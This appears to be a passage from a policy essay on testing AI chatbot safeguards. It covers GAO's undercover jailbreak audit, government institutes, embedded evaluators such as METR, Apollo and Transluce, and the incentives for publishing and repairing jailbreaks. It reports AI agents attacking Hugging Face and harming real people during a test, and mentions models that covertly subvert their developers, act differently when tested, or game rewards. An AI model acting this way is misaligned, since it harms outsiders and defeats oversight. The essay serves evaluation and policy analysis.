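OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded that three, or less than 1 percent, fell short of its current policy. FedScoop describes a similar count from an unnamed company, in which about a third of more than 300 prompts got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, was unimpressed, saying, "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

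Both sides could be right. An attacker doesn't need a high success rate to get a usable plan. A few bad answers may be enough, or many answers that each look harmless. A company that grades each response separately could miss a plan built from harmless-looking answers. But OpenAI was grading itself against its own policy, and GAO has published no transcripts, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's count of three.

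SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) replied that GAO had used paid American accounts, for which the company has separate moderation rules. Brinsa notes that the company considers these accounts less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but anyone planning an attack in the United States can buy a subscription.

GAO's report makes no recommendations to companies, Congress or federal agencies. GAO concludes that the technology can be dangerous in its current state and that misuse is a growing risk. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks. Senators could ask the companies at a hearing what they have changed, but finding out whether the changes work would require another test.

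### What the companies couldn't arrange

A company that agrees to a test usually knows who the testers are and may have set up their accounts. It can exempt those accounts from bans so that the work isn't interrupted, or give the testers a programming interface that skips some of the product's own checks. These arrangements are sensible for studying a model, but they leave out some of the safeguards a real attacker would face. GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts on the ordinary website, so their test covered account monitoring as well as the model. It also found that SpaceXAI's rules differed for paying customers, which a test through a special account could easily have missed.

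A company that doesn't know it is being tested also can't strengthen its filter on the test subject for a few weeks, steer the testers toward a topic where its product does well, or ask for the results to stay private.

A university team could have bought the same subscriptions, but it would have risked more, because a suspended account might have ended the rest of its research. It would also have had more trouble getting answers from the companies. The Northeastern and Ben-Gurion teams had received acknowledgments, "out of scope" replies or no reply, while GAO got interviews with all four companies and a written reply from each. GAO's ways around the safeguards were already well known. Much of what it added to existing research came from its authority to get these responses and from having staff who could visit the places in the plans.

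### What four tests can't show

GAO tested each chatbot only once, so its results are weak evidence of how often the safeguards fail. A method that works only half the time on each chatbot would still succeed in all four tests in about one of every 16 such studies, so four successes are compatible with safeguards that stop many attackers. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

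The study can't rank the companies either, and couldn't have even if GAO had named them, because each chatbot faced only one of the two scenarios and the investigators changed their prompts as they went. The four products may not be equally weak, despite their identical results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that when FAR.AI tested later models from the same companies in July, under identical conditions, the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI was measuring something different, universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but a spread that wide is still evidence that the products differ.

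The test's biggest weakness is that it didn't compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. GAO says the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, when this would otherwise take weeks or months. That time saving is the reason to worry about chatbots giving out public information. But GAO had no second group of investigators trying to write the same plans with a search engine, so the weeks or months are an estimate. Adding such a group would have cost little compared with the rest of the audit. The companies' usual reply that the information is already public would look weak if that group had needed a month, but if it had needed two days, the study would mostly be about how much anyone can find online.

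GAO was right to leave out its prompts and the contents of the plans. But it also withheld which results belonged to which company, so customers learned nothing that would help them choose a chatbot. Naming the companies would have risked being unfair, since one unlucky test could have made a product look like the dangerous one. Running more tests on each chatbot would have been a better way to reduce that risk than withholding the names.

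### Testing by consent in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that checked Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, tests models with their developers' cooperation. On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the center new models before release to test for security weaknesses. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website within a week. The link first led to an error message and later to the center's own site. The deletion removed the official account of what the companies had agreed to, though it doesn't show that the agreements had ended.

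President Trump's executive order of June 2 was supposed to give such testing a regular process. It called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The export-control order against Anthropic came soon after the executive order, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer can still refuse a test under the framework, but after June it would have to consider what might happen to its product if it did.

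Access before release is an advantage over GAO's method because a problem found then can be fixed before the model reaches customers. Thirty days is also longer than the week or less that outside evaluators had with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. However, the public has almost no way to judge how well the government uses the time. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating advanced models but was not releasing it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to share information about it. Outsiders therefore don't know which dangers the government tests for, what counts as passing, or what happens if a model fails. GAO published its scenarios, its stopping rule and the companies' objections, so readers can at least see where its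 study is weak.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret, especially if the tests draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, because companies and the public could read the framework's rules without learning any of the test questions.

### What the British institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023 and works with their developers to strengthen safeguards. For the first two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The December 2025 trends report was its first public overview.

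The institute is more open about what models can do than about how well companies protect them. It was publicly known in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built to test hacking skills, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. But the institute's trends report did not name the two systems whose safeguards it had timed.

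One possible reason is that naming a weak safeguard would direct attackers to it. Another is that companies may not mind a report that their model is powerful, whereas a report that its safeguards broke in ten minutes could make them less willing to share the next model. The first reason matters less once the company has fixed the weakness, but the second remains as long as the institute relies on companies' consent. The institute also does joint research with some of the companies it evaluates, including Google DeepMind.

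In August 2026 the institute reported a failure in one of its own hacking tests. It had given AI agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how staff design the tests. By October 1 the institute could resume most of its work. Testers with privileged access can do damage that a person typing into a public chatbot usually can't, so they need stronger security.

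### Does repeated testing make safeguards stronger?

The best public evidence that testing might make chatbots safer is that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes on one system to more than seven hours on a later one. Testing could plausibly produce such a change, because when the institute reports a jailbreak, the company blocks it, and the testers have to look for something harder next time.

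The figures can't show that this is what happened. The institute compared two systems without saying whether the same company made both, and a company might have spent more on safeguards because of its own staff's findings, public criticism or fear of regulation. The time needed to break a system also depends on the attacker. An expert who has broken several generations of a product should get faster with practice, which would make the real improvement larger than fortyfold. An expert who started with the wrong idea could make the improvement look larger than it was. A company's cooperation doesn't guarantee a strong product either, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weakest models in FAR.AI's ranking.

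GAO's investigators posed as novices and got what they wanted from every chatbot in less than 12 hours. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British result, because the investigators needed one plan, not a universal jailbreak, and they weren't asking about biology, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had found to be among the best-defended areas. Governments and companies have concentrated on biology for years. If repeated testing does strengthen safeguards, it seems to do so mainly on the subjects that people keep testing.

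## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither GAO's investigators nor a university team could see how a company trains a chatbot, or how its staff use models it hasn't released. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to show some of this to evaluators embedded in the companies. Anthropic's evaluators got much wider access than OpenAI's. But when the first major report came out in November, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

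### The September pledges and the autumn agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and proposed a way for outsiders to check that they did. Each company would give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to a passage Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would go ahead on its own.

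OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). He was responding to Anthropic, but he was also under pressure because OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Details of the attack had shaken the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

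Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its own agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. A company could keep this pledge while showing its evaluators far less than an employee sees.

Anthropic acted first. *An update on independent evaluators*, which it published on October 15, 2026, names METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, as the first group with employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes, but it can require redactions.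 Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four groups, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
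- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The two have also agreed in outline on a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task.
- Goodfire will study the models' inner computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

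The table compares the main terms. OpenAI negotiated with each group separately, so some entries in its column apply to only one or two groups.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve Transluce's team |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
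| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, records and staff |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in the company | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can ask for it, but not just because a finding is unfavorable (Apollo Research) |
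| Delay and veto | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Disagreements | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted evidence | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

### What evaluators can see from inside

Outside groups used to get a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before customers see it, and a model that behaves badly then could interfere with the training of its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs.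 Somebody with only a subscription can't examine a company's internal use of models or its procedures.

Another problem is that models may behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. An evaluator who can also see training records and everyday internal use has more evidence than one who sees only test results. Apollo Research was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made these arguments, so it was recommending its own line of work. But the arguments don't depend on who does the evaluating.

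Earlier exercises give the case some support. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. According to a summary of that exercise linked in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. University researchers also have trouble verifying companies' claims to have fixed a jailbreak, but they can at least retest the public chatbot.

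EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Tests run inside a company are hard for others to repeat because nobody outside has the same records. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI takes over much of the work of building better AI, models could improve faster than anyone can check them. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

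About nine of those eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the report is only an early test of the new terms. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the report, Brinsa (2026) writes that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

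Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Test scores alone gave 1.9 times in the main analysis and between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other assumptions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the doubling, and far more readers will probably see that figure than the range.

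METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private reports. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company's analysis justified, which someone with only the public report could not have known.

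### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. In a summary at the top, METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". A table in the report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of progress in Anthropic's algorithms and details of its forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

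Anthropic told METR that the main reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, repeated this on X and added that the information was commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason for withholding this material is serious, because a report meant to warn that AI research is speeding up would defeat its purpose if competitors learned from it how to speed up further. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any useful evidence about the pace of a company's research, and withholding it also protects the company's commercial lead. Readers can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

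The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were uncertain how to put it together. Another expert reading the same records might have reached a different figure. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI provides a weaker check by sending the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company about anything the public doesn't see.

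Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned examination of how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't reacting to a bad result. But this division is one of the better measures of a company's priorities, and the public still has only Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic's power to set the scope mattered more here than its power to edit the report.

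### Ties, money and small staffs

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the plan in September, a month before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges complained that METR had close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants are much stricter. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

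The best reply to doubts about METR's independence is its record. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered little evidence of the overall risk. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would be very unlikely to publish such criticism. But one critical review doesn't show that friendship has never softened another. METR could reduce that doubt by keeping people with close personal ties to a company off the team that evaluates it.

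A job offer from the company being evaluated is a more specific conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. OpenAI's protocol for its four assessors includes cooling-off periods, presumably to deal with moves between evaluators and AI companies. These periods will be needed because few people can do this work and AI companies want to hire them.

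METR is fairly independent of AI companies financially. According to its funding page, it has not accepted funding from them and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does make significant use of free access to the companies' models, which it would have to replace if a company cut it off, so it isn't completely independent. But a grant would give a company more influence over METR's salaries and plans than free model access does.

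Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI, and even to the public if it makes models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an outside judgment of the company.

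The objection about authority has no complete answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR noted in its report that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it criticized them anyway. Anthropic has made its promise so publicly that breaking it would be embarrassing. That publicity protects METR fairly well against losing its access entirely, but less well against small refusals, which attract little attention.

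Transluce found a sensible way to discourage small refusals. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. It will also document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessments. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but it knows in advance that Transluce will publish the refusal.

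The last objection is that there are too few evaluators. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders, and it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if all six of its people at Anthropic worked full time, they could follow only a small part of what the company does. METR can afford to grow, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But new staff will take time to find and train, and Anthropic says its own models are speeding up its research. To keep up, the evaluators may have to use the same models, and they mostly get these for free from the companies they are evaluating.

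### OpenAI's narrower terms

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics quickly pointed out that the November agreements don't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but wrote that they did not meet Altman's commitment. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

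OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's statement is probably true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Transluce will see raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and many records from earlier training and tests. No university team gets anything like this. Transluce nevertheless says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, so one of OpenAI's own assessors agrees with the critics on this point. A pilot with limited access would have been a reasonable first step if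 Altman hadn't promised more two months earlier.

The rules on conversations may matter more than the missing Slack access. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee would have good reason to stay silent, because asking to talk would reveal the worry to the employer. OpenAI can defend the rule as protection against leaks, and the companies do have secrets worth stealing, but the rule discourages employees from sharing the information outsiders most need.

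Even when a conversation is approved, Apollo Research can't publish information from it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement is fair to OpenAI when an employee is mistaken or only partly informed, but it also means that readers may learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something without learning what it was.

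Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The group plans two public reports, one on whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control and another on tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions the group couldn't assess. Readers will be able to judge how much the restrictions limited the evaluation, but not what the evaluators would have found without them.

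Transluce accepted a restriction that is harder to defend, which bars it from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Access to those models is one of the main reasons to work inside the company. The public report will cover released models, which outsiders can already test in part. If OpenAI wants to keep competitors from learning what it is building, it could remove a model's name and technical details and still let Transluce say whether OpenAI's tests had missed serious problems.

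### What this leaves to other testers

Very little of this work tests the safeguards of chatbots in public use. METR's report on Anthropic was about the speed of research. OpenAI's first assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", and those safeguards are mostly meant to catch a model that acts against its developer, unlike the filters that stop a customer from getting help with a weapon. A model could pass all these assessments and still be easy to jailbreak, because a jailbroken chatbot is usually doing what its user asked.

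Transluce's work comes closest to the concerns of ordinary users. It will look at manipulation, among other things, and its published results will cover products that people can use. But its task is to judge whether OpenAI's tests are good enough, not to attack ChatGPT as a customer would. Given SecureBio's specialty, its work for Anthropic may deal more directly with misuse.

This is a reasonable use of scarce access. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak Claude or ask ChatGPT about self-harm, but only a few dozen people outside the companies can look at a training run. If METR's six staff spent their time writing jailbreaks, they would repeat what universities and bounty hunters already do, and nobody else would do their other work.

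Evaluators inside a company could do some safeguard tests much better than anyone outside, such as checking how often the filters block harmless questions from real customers, or whether a repair has stopped close variants of a reported jailbreak. They could also read the kind of records in which OpenAI found hundreds of users asking about poisons and biological weapons, and count how many got a useful answer. Amodei's description of the job, which includes checking safety commitments and reporting incidents, is broad enough to cover all of this, but the tasks that OpenAI assigned in November are not.

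## Why some findings are published and repaired and others are not

Outsiders still do most of the work of finding jailbreaks in public chatbots. The tester then decides whether to publish a finding, and the company decides whether a repair is worthwhile. Both decisions can have little to do with how dangerous the jailbreak is.

### What researchers gain and risk

Academics build careers on publications, and a new jailbreak makes a fairly quick paper. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando complained that the field had turned into a contest for slightly higher success rates. Rando, who has published attacks on ChatGPT, wanted researchers to look for new kinds of weakness instead of variations on old ones. According to the full post on the ICLR conference's blog, some colleagues disagreed, arguing that even incremental papers draw people into the field and build shared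 knowledge. That is a good reason to let students write such papers, but a company learns little from another variation on a weakness it already knows about.

The contest also rewards generous scoring. In *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people checked 330 chatbot answers to jailbreak prompts, excluding any that contained an obvious refusal. Only about 22 percent fully answered the harmful question. Five automatic scoring methods taken from jailbreak papers agreed with the human labels 69 to 80 percent of the time. This is poor, because a program that labeled every jailbreak attempt a failure would have agreed 78 percent of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one type of attack on open models succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when software only looked for certain keywords, but 2.7 percent of the time when an AI model judged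 the answers by stricter criteria. A company may therefore have good reason to doubt a reported success rate.

Researchers get little academic credit for warning a company first. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and found none that clearly reported coordinated disclosure. Many tested older open models that may no longer have maintainers, so there was sometimes no obvious person to warn. But papers on newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 computer security papers (22 percent) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The share must be higher among papers that had vulnerabilities to disclose, because many of the 1,154 were about other subjects.

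Lent and colleagues also point out that reviewers like to see an attack tested on many models, which software makes easy, but each additional company means more personal correspondence. While waiting to publish, the researcher also risks another team publishing first. The team that found ChatGPT's data leak took that risk for 90 days.

Money can make up for some of this, but companies seldom offer it for jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted them as eligible reports. Of the 33 companies with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary security holes, nine paid more than for most holes of similar severity, and four paid less. A tester who wants to earn money is usually better off looking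 for a flaw that would let an attacker steal data. Testers respond quickly to such rewards, as the $50 prizes at DEF CON showed.

Bounty payments can also keep a finding out of the research literature. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks. Some came from published papers, but most came from experienced testers who had attacked working safeguards through Anthropic's bounty or for the British and American governments. Developers evidently learn a good deal from unpublished jailbreaks.

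Fear of a ban can lead researchers to choose a milder test or a more tolerant company, as some told the organizers of the safe-harbor campaign. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbor in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18 percent of those that didn't. That is encouraging, but a safe harbor limited to eligible reports does little for jailbreakers when most policies exclude jailbreaks. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) states that its experiments strictly followed the companies' terms of service. Those terms have often forbidden attempts to get past safeguards, so the statement may reflect researchers' worries more than the rules themselves.

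Researchers may also depend on developers for free credits, grants or their next job. Gray Swan's contest offered its best attackers fast-tracked interviews, and Nicholas Carlini had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic by 2026. It is much harder to show that this dependence changes what researchers publish. METR relies on free access to Anthropic's models and has still criticized the company in public. Dependence more likely affects which projects researchers start, but nobody can count the studies they decide not to do.

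Finally, many researchers worry about helping attackers. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), which reviews papers on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks, found that 27 released their code or prompts and 27 withheld them. The researchers who withheld material took no other concrete precaution, such as warning a developer or giving defenders specific advice. Withholding an attack protects the public from readers who would misuse it, but it doesn't get the flaw it exploits repaired.

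### What companies weigh

A company has more to lose from a jailbreak that other people know about. In 2023 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic blocked the Carnegie Mellon team's published examples within about a week of newspaper coverage. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks that had no such publicity when the researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20. They received no meaningful feedback. They then found the addresses of individual Anthropic scientists on published papers, and those scientists promised to pass the report on. Anthropic has since opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks. For OpenAI the researchers filled in a form, and for Google they used the feedback function in Gemini. A company can't decide whether a repair is worthwhile if the report never reaches anyone who could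 make it. The 2023 and 2026 cases differ in more than publicity, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

Pressure from governments can be much stronger. An export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, and a new filter was part of getting it back. Softer government pressure may also matter. Piao and colleagues identified nine companies that actively encouraged reports of AI flaws. Three of them cited government-backed safety commitments in their policies, though those three may already have cared more about safety.

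Companies weigh these pressures against the work a repair takes and the harm it can do to the product. Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies gave for excluding certain AI flaws from their programs. Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be "completely infeasible", and OpenAI wrote that problems in a model's behavior often can't be fixed directly. GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Companies have an interest in saying this, but academics who attack their products largely agree that such flaws are hard to fix. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argued that the security problems of language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve than those researchers had struggled with for the previous decade.

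False refusals are often a filter's bigger drawback, because it checks every request and almost all requests are harmless. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published jailbreaks against ten models and found that GPT-5.1, a commercial product, was far more vulnerable to one family of attacks than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI. They suggest this is because commercial assistants have to handle many legitimate requests that resemble those attacks, whereas a developer can make a research model more cautious. This is only a guess about OpenAI's reasons, but it fits what Anthropic's customers experienced when Fable 5 came out with unusually broad filters.

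### A simple model of repair

A company that cared only about its own costs would repair a jailbreak when

r·q·L > C + N·e·v

The left side is what the company expects to gain from the repair over some period, such as a year. L is its loss if the jailbreak leads to serious misuse or a scandal, q is the probability of that without a repair, and r is the share of the risk that the repair removes. The right side is the cost of the repair. C is the engineering work, N is the number of requests the chatbot receives in that period, e is the added rate of false refusals, and v is the business or goodwill the company loses with each one.

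Suppose a scandal would cost the company $10 million and a repair would remove 90 percent of the risk. The engineering costs $100,000. The chatbot gets 100 million requests, the repair wrongly blocks one more in every thousand, and each of those costs $1. False refusals then cost another $100,000, for a total of $200,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

If only the tester and the company know about the jailbreak, q might be 0.02. The repair is worth 0.9 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $180,000, so the company loses $20,000 by making it. Now the tester announces that the paper will come out in 90 days. More people will know about the jailbreak, and reporters will be able to write that the company knew and did nothing. If this raises q to 0.10, the same repair is worth $900,000, so the company gains $700,000 by making it.

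The company may also be able to build a cheaper filter that recognizes only the reported prompt. Suppose this filter costs $10,000 to build, causes a hundredth as many false refusals, and removes only 20 percent of the risk because attackers can often reword the prompt.

| | Broad repair | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk removed (r) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $11,000 |
| Net gain without a deadline (q = 0.02) | −$20,000 | $29,000 |
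| Net gain with a deadline (q = 0.10) | $700,000 | $189,000 |

Without a deadline, only the narrow filter is worth building, but a deadline makes the broad repair the better choice if it is available at this price. No broad repair was available at this price for ChatGPT's leaked training data, and OpenAI built only a narrow filter despite the deadline, as the model predicts.

The result is also sensitive to false refusals. Anthropic's revised filters raised refusals by 0.38 points, almost four times the rate in the example. Putting that figure into the model raises the total cost to $480,000, though it covers a whole set of filters rather than a single repair. With a deadline, a repair would still be worth making at that cost, but not if each false refusal cost $3 instead of $1, which would bring the total to $1.24 million. Companies know their own N and can measure e, but they have to guess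 q and L, and a manager who doesn't want to delay a product can easily guess low.

### Harm that costs the company nothing

The model's most serious omission is harm to people who aren't the company's customers and can't make it pay. Suppose the event that costs the company $10 million also does $50 million of damage to strangers. The broad repair is then worth $1.08 million when everyone's losses are counted, even without a deadline, which is more than five times its cost. The company would still leave the jailbreak unrepaired, because the repair is worth only $180,000 to the company itself. Legal liability could add some of the strangers' losses to L, but only if the strangers could trace the damage to a particular chatbot.

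Companies' disclosure policies fit this pattern. Piao and colleagues found that nine of the ten companies that took a position on model extraction accepted reports of it. In model extraction, an outsider copies a model by querying it, which threatens the company's intellectual property. Only three of 11 companies accepted reports of jailbreaks. In a public database of AI incidents, 41 percent involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but just 5 percent of the companies accepted reports about such content. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That test suits ordinary security flaws, where the usual danger is that one user will get access to another's data, but it misses cases where a user gets help from a chatbot and then harms someone who has never used it.

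Self-interest is one possible explanation. Another is that model extraction is easier to define than a harmful answer, and a company can more easily tell whether it has stopped it. The study covered only published policies, and some companies run private programs or accept reports without advertising that they do. Still, the difficulty of defining and fixing harmful answers doesn't fully explain why so few companies want to hear about them.

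The model also leaves out some of the harm from false refusals. If a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse about a dangerous dose, v includes the chance that the nurse cancels a subscription but not any harm to the patient. A company that thinks only of scandal could therefore repair too much as well as too little, particularly after an embarrassing news story.

When the same jailbreak works on every leading chatbot, reporters have less reason to single out one company, and each company can point to the others. But if a researcher names the only product that failed, L rises for that company alone. This is one argument for publishing comparable results by name, as FAR.AI did.

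### Evidence from ordinary software

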